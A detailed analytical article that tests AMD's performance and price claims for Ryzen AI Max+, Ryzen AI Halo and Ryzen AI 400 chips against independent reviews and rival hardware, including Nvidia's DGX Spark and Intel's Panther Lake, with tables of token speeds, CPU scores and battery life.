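The AMD machine was about 4 percent slower with the smaller model, so its advantage there came entirely from its lower price. It was about 9 percent faster with the larger model. AMD rounded its ratios to one decimal place, so either speed figure could be off by about three percentage points.

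More Than Moore suggests that AMD chose this measure because the Max+ could not win a direct speed comparison. That is true of prompt processing, but the calculation shows that the two machines were close at token generation, as their similar memory bandwidth would suggest. AMD's test measured almost only token generation, because the prompt was a single sentence asking how long a ball takes to fall 10 metres.

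The price advantage started to shrink within a week. On 12 January, Framework raised the base price of its 128 GB model from $1,999 to $2,459 because of the memory shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *DIY PC maker Framework finally succumbs to RAM apocalypse*. Adding that $460 to AMD's figure lowers the ratio for GPT-OSS 120B from 1.7 to 1.44. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, Framework's chief executive, Patel (2026), records further increases for the 128 GB model between February and June.

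AMD also promised "leadership tokens-per-second-per-dollar" for the Ryzen AI Halo in January, before the machine had a price. By May the Halo cost $3,999 and the DGX Spark had risen to $4,699, or 1.18 times as much. Combined with the 7 percent speed lead that AMD measured that month with GPT-OSS 120B, this gives the Halo about 1.26 times the tokens per second per dollar, much less than 1.7. Tom's Hardware notes that ASUS sells a cheaper computer with the same Nvidia chip, which would reduce the Halo's lead further.

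In the same blog post, AMD claims that GPT-OSS 120B runs about ten times faster than Meta's Llama 3 70B on the Max+ 395. AMD correctly attributes the difference mainly to the newer model's mixture-of-experts design, since Llama 3 70B is dense.

### The comparison with o4-mini

AMD also used GPT-OSS 120B to argue that a Max+ computer offers "cloud quality" AI. It compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, on two tests. GPT-OSS scored about 80 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 90 percent on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

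AMD took the scores for both tests from research papers and software repositories, according to the endnote, and did not run either test itself. This is acceptable in principle, because a model should give equally good answers on any computer that runs it at the same precision. But the comparison is evidence about OpenAI's model, and AMD's chip matters only because it can load that model.

The scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to reason. OpenAI reports 80.1 percent on GPQA Diamond at the high reasoning setting and 67.1 percent at the low one. The high setting can be slow on a home computer. On a difficult mathematics test, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B wrote an average of over 20,000 tokens per problem. If the 120B model wrote as much at the 56 tokens per second that Addison measured on the Halo, each answer would take about six minutes.

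Another weakness, according to HotHardware, is that the GPT-OSS models had very high hallucination rates, meaning they often stated false information as fact. A good score on two exams doesn't make the local model a full replacement for a cloud service.

### ROCm's "up to five times"

AMD said in its January press release that ROCm, its software platform for running AI on its GPUs, had improved AI performance by up to five times in a year. The release was mostly about laptop chips and small computers, but the endnote for that claim describes a desktop computer with a Radeon AI Pro R9700 graphics card and a 16-core processor.

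The slide deck has more relevant results, comparing ROCm 7.1.1 with version 6.4 in ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video. On a Ryzen AI Max+ 395, the image model SDXL ran 2.6 times faster and another, Flux S, ran 5.2 times faster. The Radeon card ran a video model 5.4 times faster. AMD therefore has evidence of a fivefold gain on one of its PC chips, but only for one image model. It gives no such result for Ryzen AI 400, which ROCm was only beginning to support.

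A gain that large from software alone also suggests the old version used the hardware inefficiently. HotHardware reports that an earlier test of the original Flux model on a Max+ 395 took more than ten minutes per image. If the fivefold gain applied there, each image would still take about two minutes.

Language models did not necessarily benefit from ROCm. In its January comparison with DGX Spark, AMD instead ran them through Vulkan, a general programming interface for GPUs.

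### The Halo's lead of 4 to 14 percent

In May, AMD tested a pre-production Halo against DGX Spark with four mixture-of-experts models, both running Linux. AMD's *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*, the Halo's product page, gives these leads in tokens per second:

| Model | Halo's lead |
|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash 30B | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4% |

The Spark has 7 percent more memory bandwidth, so its specifications suggest it should have won narrowly. AMD's software probably came closer to the limit of its hardware, and a later update to Nvidia's software could put the Spark ahead.

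AMD calculated the speeds with a context of 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. With a prompt this short, the Spark's faster prompt processing saves only a fraction of a second. A programmer who gives a model several source files, or an office worker who gives it a long report, may use hundreds of times as many tokens. Addison found that with 32,000 tokens already in memory, the Halo still generated text faster, but the Spark finished the whole turn sooner because it processed the new input faster.

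In an endnote to a later version of *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*, AMD reports that the Halo processes 446 input tokens per second and generates 36 output tokens per second at a context of 128,000 tokens, but it doesn't name the AI model used. At that speed, the Halo would need almost five minutes to read a 128,000-token prompt.

AMD used these speeds to claim that a Halo costs as little as a sixth as much as a cloud service over three years. The cloud price is for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the Halo is busy for eight hours every day, the equivalent cloud bill is about $28,200, while the Halo and its electricity cost about $4,600. The cloud is cheaper if the machine is busy for less than about 1.3 hours a day. The calculation treats a token from the unnamed local model as worth the same as one from Claude.

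### "Up to 34 percent faster" agent orchestration

By summer AMD was promoting a different measure, the time needed to finish a job. AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that buyers should look at this as well as tokens per second, because an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, does much of its work on the CPU.

AMD wrote its own benchmark to test this, the Hermes Executive Presentation Agent. On each machine, the agent had to turn 302 files into a presentation for a company's board:

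1. It read the files, using text recognition on the scanned ones, and split them into 801 pieces.
2. It converted each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it could find relevant passages.
3. It selected the evidence and passed it to Qwen 3.6 35B, which wrote the presentation and a supporting memo.
4. It checked the results against fixed rules.

Both machines passed every check in all five runs. The table shows AMD's timings, with the second and third rows calculated by subtraction:

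| Part of the job | Halo | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and routing, on the CPU | 71.5 s | 139.6 s |
| Other preparation on the CPU | 80.6 s | 90.3 s |
| The rest, mainly text generation on the GPU | 159.5 s | 137.2 s |
| Total | 311.6 s | 367.1 s |

The 34 percent is the time saved on the two CPU rows together. For the whole job, the Halo took 15 percent less time.

The Halo's lead depends on the embedding step in the first row. Without it, the Spark would finish in 227.5 seconds and the Halo in 240.1. AMD ran the embedding model on the CPU of both machines, although a GPU can also do this work. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found that the Spark could embed more than 100 sentences at a time. If using its GPU had cut the Spark's embedding time from 139.6 seconds to less than 84, the Spark would have beaten the Halo's published total, although AMD could have used the Halo's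 GPU too. An office that reused the embeddings for its next presentation would also lose most of the Halo's advantage.

AMD's broader argument still has merit. Many programs run small jobs like this on the CPU, and StorageReview also found that the Halo's CPU compressed files and compiled software faster than the Spark's.

The benchmark also casts doubt on the May results, in which AMD reported a 4 percent lead for the Halo with the same Qwen model and a 100-token context. AMD concedes that the Spark ran the model faster in the longer job.

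AMD's last figure is that the Halo costs 27 percent less per completed job, 1.3 cents against 1.8. About half of the saving comes from the Halo's lower price and half from its shorter completion time. The calculation leaves out electricity and assumes that the computer makes presentations nonstop for three years, about 304,000 in total.

### What the tests can establish

AMD's figures mostly match its endnotes, and there is little reason to doubt that its machines reached these speeds. Anyone with the same computers could repeat most of the tests, except where AMD has left out details such as screen brightness. The results are good evidence that one computer beat another at a particular job, but AMD chose which jobs to test.

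The May product page compares the Halo with Nvidia's DGX Spark only on language models, and with an Apple Mac Mini only on generating images, music and 3D objects. Token generation does not show the Spark's advantage in arithmetic, and image generation favours the Halo because its GPU is larger than the Mac's. The endnote lists eleven models for the Apple test, but the chart shows only nine, omitting the two that generate video. By late November, AMD had replaced both comparisons with ones against Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H and Apple's M5 Pro, and had dropped the DGX Spark from the charts.

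AMD's published comparisons with the Spark don't measure how long a user waits for the first word after a long prompt, or how the machines perform when handling many requests at once. StorageReview found the Halo two to four times slower than the Spark in most of its tests with many simultaneous requests.

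## Independent tests of Ryzen AI 400 computers

The review site Notebookcheck has published detailed results from its standard tests of two Ryzen AI 400 chips, the 12-core HX 470 and the 10-core Ryzen AI 9 465. Both are only slightly faster than the chips they replaced. Intel's new chips have caught up with them in some tests and passed them in others.

### Why the same chip gives different results

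The choice of computer can matter more than the choice of chip. Notebookcheck's *Our first AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX Pro 470 benchmarks are in* lists a Bosgame mini PC with an HX 470 and a Dell laptop with the PRO version of that chip, both with the same 16-unit GPU. In the graphics test 3DMark Time Spy, the mini PC scored 3,750 points, 42 percent more than the laptop's 2,639.

Power and cooling probably account for much of that gap. A manufacturer sets one power limit for short bursts and a lower one for sustained work. Ngo's *BOSGAME VTA-439 review* lists the mini PC's limits as 75 and 65 watts. The ASUS Zenbook S16, a thin 16-inch laptop with the Ryzen AI 9 465, has limits of 45 and 35 watts, and its cooling cannot sustain even the lower one. In *The perfect everyday laptop with AMD Ryzen 400*, Osthoff and Avdyushkin found that it settled at about 29 watts after five minutes of heavy load, a drop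 that a two-minute benchmark does not capture.

The Zenbook's scores also come from its Performance mode, in which the fans reach about 50 decibels. The reviewers recommend the quieter modes for everyday use, so most owners will normally get slower performance than the published scores show.

Memory bandwidth also varies. The Bosgame's DDR5-5600 has a theoretical bandwidth of about 90 GB/s, compared with 137 GB/s for the Zenbook's memory. In *Minisforum AI X1 Pro with Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 review*, Bade raises the possibility of a memory bottleneck in another mini PC and calls the computer "Powerful, but not optimally configured".

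Some odd results don't reflect the hardware's speed. In Cinebench R15, an old rendering test, the Zenbook scored 188 points on one core, against 293 for an earlier Zenbook with the Ryzen AI 9 365. Both chips boost to 5.0 GHz, so a real drop of 36 percent is implausible. Windows probably ran the test on one of the new chip's compact Zen 5c cores, which reach only 3.3 GHz.

### The HX 470 against the HX 370

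Notebookcheck's *Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 vs. Ryzen AI 9 HX 370* compares the Bosgame with the site's results for at least two dozen computers that use the older chip:

| Test | HX 470 in the Bosgame | Average HX 370 | Best HX 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall CPU rating | 83.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Cinebench R23, all cores | 23,997 | 20,658 | 23,902 |
| Cinebench R23, one core | 2,091 | 2,011 | 2,049 |
| Geekbench 6.7, all cores | 15,842 | 14,644 | 16,311 |
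| 7-Zip compression, all cores | 78,767 | 78,580 | 84,735 |
| Converting 20 documents to PDF (lower is better) | 59.3 s | 54.0 s | 46.8 s |

The Bosgame's overall rating is 7 percent above the HX 370 average and slightly below that of the best HX 370 machine, a Razer gaming laptop. The older chip's ratings range from 67.3 to 83.9, so the highest is 25 percent above the lowest. Some of the Bosgame's 7 percent lead probably comes from its high power limit, because the HX 370 average includes small portable computers with much less room for cooling.

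The Bosgame's combined 3DMark graphics rating was 12 percent above the average for computers with the same GPU design, but only 2 percent above that of a GMK mini PC with an HX 370. An HX 470 with faster memory might do a little better. Notebookcheck concludes that the new chip is "little more than a rebrand" and suggests buying the older one to save money.

In a review of the same Bosgame, Ngo writes that the HX 470 can be up to 15 percent faster, which is about its lead over the GMK machine in Cinebench. LinuxLinks' *BOSGAME VTA-439*, which reviews the same model running Linux, describes the gains over the HX 370 as "generally modest rather than dramatic".

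Notebookcheck found a similar CPU result when it compared the PRO versions. The HX PRO 470 in the Dell was a few percent faster on average than the HX PRO 370 in a Lenovo ThinkPad. But the Dell was about 20 percent slower in graphics, and its Cinebench R15 score fell 17 percent when the site ran the test repeatedly.

The price difference is sometimes larger than the speed difference. The Bosgame cost $1,050 with 32 GB of memory. TechRadar's *I tested the Bosgame BeyondMax M6* gives a price below $900 for the same company's HX 370 model, and Bade's *Mini-PC with top price-performance reviewed* gives around $1,000 for another HX 370 mini PC. The new Zenbook's list price is €1,799, compared with €1,700 for the Ryzen AI 9 365 version, but it also has 32 GB of memory instead of 24.

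### The Ryzen AI 9 465 in a thin laptop

The Zenbook S16 allows a closer comparison between generations because ASUS kept nearly the same case. Notebookcheck's *AMD Ryzen AI 400 Performance Analysis* measured the whole laptop's power draw with an external monitor attached, so that the built-in screens did not affect the result.

With one core busy, the new Zenbook scored 115 points in Cinebench 2024 and drew 26.2 watts. The older Zenbook with an HX 370 scored 113.6 points and drew 31.2 watts. The new machine did about 20 percent more work per watt, which the site takes as a sign of improvements in manufacturing. ASUS also changed other components, so the chip may not account for the whole gain.

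With every core busy, the older Zenbook was more efficient, scoring 921 points while drawing 46.7 watts. When Notebookcheck limited the new laptop's 465 to 28 watts, the laptop drew almost the same power but scored 842. The older laptop's HX 370 has two more cores, and spreading the work over more cores lets each run at a lower, more efficient speed.

The Zenbook review also compared the 465 with Intel's Core Ultra 9 288V in an Acer laptop. The 465 scored 68 percent higher in Cinebench R23 with all cores and finished a Blender render in 184 seconds, while the Intel chip took 330. These results support AMD's claim of a large lead over the 288V in programs that use every core, although AMD tested the faster HX 470.

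Among the games tested, the 465 was 25 percent faster in X-Plane, 8 percent faster in GTA V and 3 percent faster in Dota 2, but 11 percent slower in Final Fantasy XV and 16 percent slower in Strange Brigade. The two laptops were practically level on average. These results don't disprove AMD's claimed 12 percent lead for the HX 470, which has four more GPU units than the 465.

### Battery life

Osthoff and Avdyushkin also compared the laptops' battery life in a Wi-Fi browsing test, with the screens at 150 candelas per square metre, a moderate indoor brightness. Dividing each battery's capacity by its running time gives the average power draw:

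| Laptop | Chip | Battery | Browsing time | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG Gram Pro 16 | Intel Core Ultra 7 256V | 77 Wh | 19.6 h | 3.9 W |
| Lenovo ThinkPad X9-15 | Intel Core Ultra 7 258V | 80 Wh | 17.5 h | 4.6 W |
| Acer Swift 16 AI | Intel Core Ultra 9 288V | 70 Wh | 13.2 h | 5.3 W |
| HP OmniBook X Flip 16 | Intel Core Ultra 7 258V | 68 Wh | 12.8 h | 5.3 W |
| ASUS Zenbook S16 (2026) | Ryzen AI 9 465 | 83 Wh | 13.1 h | 6.3 W |
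| ASUS Zenbook S16 (older) | Ryzen AI 9 365 | 78 Wh | 12.0 h | 6.5 W |
| ASUS Zenbook S16 (older) | Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 78 Wh | 10.7 h | 7.3 W |

The Acer lasted as long as the new Zenbook, even though the Acer's battery is 13 Wh smaller. All four Intel laptops drew less power than the AMD ones, but the screen and other parts also affect power draw. The ThinkPad and the HP have the same processor, yet the HP drew about 16 percent more power. The LG, which lasted longest, has a lower-resolution LCD screen, while the others have OLED screens.

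The new Zenbook lasted about an hour longer than the one with the Ryzen AI 9 365, and its larger battery accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference. At full brightness it lasted 7 hours and 50 minutes.

### Against Panther Lake, Apple and Qualcomm

Intel's Panther Lake chips went on sale at about the same time as Ryzen AI 400. Notebookcheck's *Intel Panther Lake Core Ultra X9 388H performance analysis* gives the Cinebench 2024 results below, except those for the HX 470, which come from Ngo's review:

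| Chip | Power limits, burst / sustained | One core | All cores | All-core points per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 465 | 45 / 35 W | 115 | 953 | 16.8 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 (mini PC) | 75 / 65 W | 122 | 1,206 | – |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | 64 / 46 W | 130 | 1,172 | 16.2 |
| Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | 63 / 41 W | 124 | 1,125 | – |
| Apple M5 (10 cores) | 30.5 / 27.5 W | 200 | 1,172 | 27.5 |
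| Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite X1E-80-100 | 50 / 35 W | 123 | 926 | 17.1 |

The 465 appears slightly more efficient than the X9 388H here, but that is because the Intel laptop has higher power limits. The last few watts given to a chip add little speed, so a fair comparison needs equal limits. Notebookcheck therefore ran both chips at 35 watts and measured what each laptop drew in total:

Ryzen AI 9 465: 930 points ÷ 54.6 watts = 17.0 points per watt

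Core Ultra X9 388H: 1,043 points ÷ 52.5 watts = 19.9 points per watt

The Intel laptop scored 12 percent higher and drew 4 percent less power, so it did 17 percent more work per watt. The power totals exceed 35 watts because they include memory, storage, fans and power supply losses.

Intel's chip has 16 cores and the 465 has ten, so this result doesn't prove that AMD's whole range is behind. At the same 35-watt limit, the 12-core HX 370 scored 1,022, 2 percent less than the X9 388H. The HX 370 also beat Intel's X7 358H at 20, 28, 35 and 45 watts. The HX 470 is a slightly faster HX 370, so it should roughly match Intel's best in this test.

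AMD's chips still lead in work that uses every core when they have plenty of power. In Cinebench R23, the HX 470 mini PC was 21 percent faster than a Panther Lake mini PC with the X7 358H and 41 percent faster than one with the Core Ultra 9 386H. In work that uses one core, however, Intel's X9 388H beat AMD's 465 by 13 percent.

Apple's M5 is far ahead of both companies' chips in single-core speed. It scored 74 percent higher than the 465 on one core and 23 percent higher on all cores, with lower power limits. The Snapdragon was 7 percent faster than the 465 on one core and 3 percent slower on all cores. It belongs to Qualcomm's first generation of Snapdragon X chips, so these results are a poor guide to the newer X2 Elite.

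Graphics are a clearer weakness for AMD. The HX 470 scored 3,750 in Time Spy, below the 4,415 that Notebookcheck measured for the Arc 140V, the GPU in Intel's previous generation. Ngo says Panther Lake mini PCs can have "much faster" graphics than AMD's, but only a few Panther Lake chips have the large GPU with 10 or 12 cores, and the rest have four. In 3DMark Steel Nomad Light, another graphics test, the M5 scored 53 percent higher than the 465, which scored 53 percent higher than a first-generation Snapdragon.

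Comparing figures from different testers can give the wrong answer. Tom's Guide's *We just benchmarked the Intel Core Ultra X9 388H* reports 16 frames per second for that chip in Cyberpunk 2077 at 1080p and Ultra settings. Osthoff and Avdyushkin report 24.3 for AMD's 465 at the same resolution and, nominally, the same settings. AMD's smaller GPU is very unlikely to be 50 percent faster than Intel's largest, so the tests must have differed in some other way.

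Battery life comparisons need the same caution. Tom's Guide measured 14 hours and 23 minutes of browsing for an ASUS Zenbook Duo with the X9 388H, over an hour more than Notebookcheck measured for the Zenbook S16. Both tests used the same brightness, but the laptops and browsing routines were different. LinuxLinks' *BOSGAME VTA-439 Mini PC running Linux* provides a better comparison because one tester used several computers for everyday tasks over many days. The HX 470 machine drew 15.9 watts on average and one with a Panther Lake Core Ultra 7 356H drew 13.5, which also favours Intel, although the test was not controlled.

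Notebookcheck recommended Intel's Panther Lake as the best choice for a new laptop in early 2026, but its later article *The Asus Zenbook S16 with AMD Ryzen 400* argues that AMD's Zen 5 design "is not outdated yet". Both judgements are reasonable, because the Zenbook is fast enough for everyday work, but buyers who care most about graphics or battery life can do better with a similarly priced Intel laptop.

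### Intel's tests against Ryzen AI 400

Intel published its own comparisons in June 2026. These are a rival's tests, and every figure is an "up to" claim:

| Test | Core Ultra 9 386H over Ryzen AI 9 465 | Core Ultra 7 355 over Ryzen AI 7 445 | Core Ultra 5 325 over Ryzen AI 5 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinebench 2024, one core | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| All cores | 18% (Geekbench) | 5% (Geekbench) | 49% (Cinebench) |
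| Web browsing (Speedometer) | 8% | 10% | 22% |
| Everyday tasks (CrossMark) | 19% (productivity score) | 11% (overall score) | 28% (overall score) |

Intel tested its 386H in a 14-inch Zenbook and AMD's 465 in the 16-inch model, so the larger laptop, if anything, should have helped AMD. The size advantage was reversed for the cheaper chips, with Intel's in a 16-inch Dell and AMD's in a 14-inch Lenovo. Intel set every laptop to its High Performance mode but did not publish power limits or measured power draw.

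Intel's claimed leads over the 465 are plausible. Notebookcheck found that the slightly faster X9 388H beat the 465 by 13 percent in single-core Cinebench and 22 percent in multi-core Geekbench. But Intel chose the ten-core 465 for the comparison. In Ngo's mini PC tests, AMD's 12-core HX 470 beat Intel's 386H by 8 percent in single-core Geekbench and 11 percent in multi-core.

Intel claims its largest leads in graphics and AI. It says the Core Ultra 7 355 is up to 67 percent faster than the Ryzen AI 7 445 in Time Spy and up to 2.3 times as fast at generating images on the GPU. The 445 is easy to beat in these tests because it has only four GPU units. Intel also claims a lead of up to 81 percent over the 465, which has 12 GPU units, in running image-recognition models on the GPU.

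### Does a higher NPU rating make a difference?

Intel tested the NPUs separately with the int8 version of Procyon AI Computer Vision, a benchmark of image-recognition models. It reports that the 386H's NPU was up to 44 percent faster than the 465's. AMD rates the 465's NPU at 50 TOPS, and no Panther Lake NPU has a higher rating, so based on the ratings alone, the 465 should have tied or led slightly. AMD's own NPU test against the 288V showed a similar mismatch. TOPS ratings are therefore a poor way to compare NPUs from different companies.

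As of December 2026, no outside tester appears to have isolated the effect of AMD's 50, 55 and 60 TOPS NPU ratings on speed or energy per task. Notebookcheck says the HX PRO 470 brings no significant gain in NPU performance, but its article includes no NPU test results. LinuxLinks has run language models on the HX 470's NPU, but tests of one chip cannot show what a higher rating adds.

The HX 470 and HX 475 would be ideal for such a test because they differ only in the NPU. A tester could run the same model on both, in otherwise identical laptops with the same driver, and record the time and energy used. If the 475 ran the model less than 9 percent faster, its advantage in practice would be smaller than the difference in the chips' ratings.

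## Tests of the Ryzen AI Halo against Nvidia's DGX Spark

Outside testers who compared the Ryzen AI Halo with Nvidia's DGX Spark in July 2026 disagreed about which to buy. HotHardware gave the Halo a "Recommended" award, while Tom's Hardware called its own verdict "mixed". They used different programs, prompt lengths and numbers of users:

- Addison, writing for the research firm Signal65, ran one request at a time on a Windows Halo with 96 GB of memory assigned to the GPU. The Spark ran Nvidia's version of Ubuntu Linux.
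- Tom's Hardware ran llama.cpp on a Linux Halo, also for one user, with longer and longer contexts. Its Nvidia machine was a Dell Pro Max GB10, which has the same GB10 chip as the Spark.
- StorageReview ran vLLM, a program for serving one model to many users, on Linux with up to 64 simultaneous requests.
- HotHardware timed chat, document and image jobs on a Windows Halo, using the popular home programs Ollama and ComfyUI. It also tested an Apple Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and 64 GB of memory.

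Of the four reports, only Addison's is labelled as commissioned research, and its text doesn't name the sponsor. AMD is the obvious candidate, because the report ends by endorsing AMD's strategy and Signal65 has published several other papers on AMD products. However, Signal65 also published a paper on Nvidia's machine in March, *NVIDIA DGX Spark Platform Arm and NVIDIA Reinvent the Workstation* (2026). Addison includes results in which the Halo loses badly, so any bias is more likely to be in the report's emphasis than in its numbers.

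### Generation and prompt speeds for one user

Addison measured these speeds in tokens per second. In the model names, "A4B" and "A3B" mean that a mixture-of-experts model uses about 4 billion and 3 billion parameters per token, respectively.

| Model | Generation, Halo | Generation, Spark | Halo ÷ Spark | Prompt, Halo | Prompt, Spark | Halo ÷ Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (dense) | 28.3 | 29.3 | 0.97 | 570 | 1,946 | 0.29 |
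| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 53.3 | 50.1 | 1.06 | 1,113 | 2,762 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (dense) | 13.0 | 11.9 | 1.09 | 274 | 806 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 63.6 | 66.9 | 0.95 | 1,273 | 2,270 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56.2 | 57.8 | 0.97 | 809 | 1,818 | 0.45 |

The difference in generation speed between the Ryzen AI Halo and the DGX Spark was too small to notice. The Spark processed prompts about 2 to 3.5 times as fast as the Halo, but this saves only a second or two on a short question.

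The Halo's memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on generation speed, so the speeds can be checked against it. The ceilings below assume files of 4.7 to 5 bits per parameter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the ceiling assumes 8 bits per parameter for the parts of the model used for every token.

| Model | Calculated ceiling, tokens/s | Measured on the Halo | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 15–16 | 13.0 | 81–86% |
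| Gemma 4 12B | 34–36 | 28.3 | 78–83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 74 | 56.2 | 76% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 102–109 | 53.3 | 49–52% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 137–145 | 63.6 | 44–47% |

The ceiling is a good guide for dense models but not for models that use very few parameters per token. Those models read so little from memory that other work, such as choosing experts and starting hundreds of small jobs on the GPU, takes much of the time. Some of their parameters may also take more than 5 bits each.

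The Spark can run the 27-billion-parameter model at no more than 16 to 17 tokens per second, and it reached about 70 percent of that. The Halo won this test despite slightly slower memory because its software used the memory better.

ServeTheHome's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Developer System Review AMD Goes for Local AI* supports most of these speeds, with about 14 tokens per second for Qwen 3.6 27B and 62 for Qwen 3.6 35B. Its result for GPT-OSS 120B is only about 45, a fifth less than Addison's figure. ServeTheHome ran that model in OpenAI's compact format, which can reach at most 51 tokens per second if the always-used parts stay at 16 bits, so the choice of model file could explain the difference. A personal blog post, *NVIDIA Spark vs AMD Ryzen AI Max*, gives around 34 tokens per second for the AMD chip and 38 for the Spark with a model of this size. The speed reported for the same chip can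 therefore vary more between testers than the two machines differ in any one test.

Prompt processing was much further from its limit. Each token needs about 54 billion operations in the dense 27-billion-parameter model, so the two machines achieved:

Halo: 274 tokens per second × 54 billion = 14.8 TFLOPS

DGX Spark: 806 tokens per second × 54 billion = 43.5 TFLOPS

The Halo used only a quarter of its rated 60 TFLOPS. If it reached the 70 percent that Jun and colleagues cite for well-optimised code, it would process about 780 tokens per second, nearly as many as the Spark did. Better software could close most of this gap, at least for short prompts. Nvidia could also improve its software, and it has more room to do so because the Spark's chip is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

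### Long prompts without a cache

The Halo falls further behind as the prompt grows. Addison timed "cold" prompts, meaning that the computer had not processed any of the text before:

| Prompt length, tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B, Halo | Qwen 3.6 27B, Spark | GPT-OSS 120B, Halo | GPT-OSS 120B, Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.3 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 | 29 s | 10 s | 10.9 s | 4.4 s |
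| 32,000 | 2.5 min | 44 s | 1.0 min | 21 s |
| 128,000 | 21.7 min | 3.9 min | 9.1 min | 2.1 min |

With GPT-OSS 120B, the Spark was about twice as fast at 2,000 tokens and more than four times as fast at 128,000.

Attention is the likely cause. A prompt four times as long needs up to sixteen times as much attention computation, while the rest of the computation quadruples. When the GPT-OSS prompt grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the Halo took nine times as long and the Spark took six times as long. That suggests the Halo's attention code was less efficient than the Spark's.

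Tom's Hardware found the same pattern on Linux with Qwen 3.6 35B, Gemma 4 12B and GPT-OSS 120B. The Halo's wait for the first token grew much faster with context length than the Dell's, reaching two to four minutes at the longest contexts. The reviewer notes that these delays would disrupt interactive work such as using a coding assistant, even if the text then appears at an acceptable speed.

### What caching changes

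People rarely send a completely new 128,000-token prompt. At each step, a coding agent resends the same instructions, conversation and files, plus a little new text. If the software has kept the key-value cache from the previous step, it only has to process the new text. Addison and Tom's Hardware both say caching makes the Halo's weakness less noticeable.

Addison measured one such step. The model already had 32,000 tokens in its cache, read a new 512-token result from a tool and wrote 128 tokens:

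| Model and machine | Wait before the answer begins | Generation, tokens/s | Whole step (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, Halo | 2.9 s | 11.6 | 14 s |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, Spark | 0.77 s | 10.7 | 12.7 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Halo | 1.3 s | 43.3 | 4.3 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Spark | 0.41 s | 38.5 | 3.7 s |

The Halo started later but wrote faster, so a longer answer would have let it catch up. With GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.89 seconds behind at the first token and gained about 0.0029 seconds on each token after that:

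0.89 ÷ 0.0029 ≈ 310 tokens

The figure for Qwen is almost the same, about 290. If these speeds held for other lengths, the Halo would finish first whenever the model wrote more than about 0.6 tokens for each new token it read. The Halo would therefore be faster for an agent that writes a long program from a short instruction, and the Spark for one that reads large files and replies with a single line.

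The Halo's slowdown from 56.2 to 43.3 tokens per second is close to the slowdown predicted from its memory bandwidth. At 32,000 tokens, the GPT-OSS cache is about 1.2 GB, and the GPU has to read it for every new token. At the 215 GB/s that whylucian lists for this chip, reading the cache adds 5.6 milliseconds per token, which gives a predicted speed of 43 tokens per second.

The same calculation, using the Spark's full bandwidth, predicts at most 46 tokens per second, but the Spark reached 38.5. Its software seems to have handled the long context less well in this test.

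Tom's Hardware's earlier *Nvidia DGX Spark review* found instead that the Spark generated text faster than a Corsair mini-PC with AMD's Max+ 395, especially at long contexts. At the longest contexts, the AMD machine took twice as long to generate the same amount of text. In July the site again found the AMD chip slower than the Nvidia one. Memory bandwidth can't explain a twofold difference, so the programs and drivers probably do. It isn't safe to assume that either machine generates text faster at long contexts without knowing which software it runs.

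### The fast first tokens in HotHardware's test

HotHardware used prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens but found the Halo and the Spark close in most tests. It described the wait for the first token with GPT-OSS 120B as "brisk". This seems to contradict the long delays that Addison and Tom's Hardware measured.

The largest dense model in the test, Llama 3.1 70B, offers a clue. HotHardware's benchmark timed out if a model did not start answering within five minutes. With a 4-bit version of the model and a 64,000-token prompt, the Mac Studio timed out but the Halo did not. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. At the 15 TFLOPS it achieved in Addison's dense test, the Halo would have taken about ten minutes to process a cold prompt of that length.

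HotHardware's software therefore probably reused a prompt it had already processed, or cut the prompt short. If so, the results apply to a conversation already under way and don't show how long the Halo takes to read a new document.

Its generation results are still useful. The two machines were nearly level with most models, but the Halo was around 30 percent slower with GPT-OSS 20B, a gap the reviewer noted was too large for the small difference in memory bandwidth to explain. Both machines generated only six or seven tokens per second with a 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, a speed the reviewer thought nobody would enjoy. The Mac Studio was generally faster with models that fitted in its memory, because its memory bandwidth is much higher.

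### Up to 64 requests at once

StorageReview used three mixes of input and output. The first had 256 tokens of each, the second had about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, and the third reversed those lengths. The table shows how many times faster the Spark was with 64 simultaneous requests:

| Model | Equal lengths | Long prompts | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
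| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (dense) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit floating point | 13.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Most of the gaps were twofold to fourfold. The machines were nearly level in only two cases, both with dense models generating long answers.

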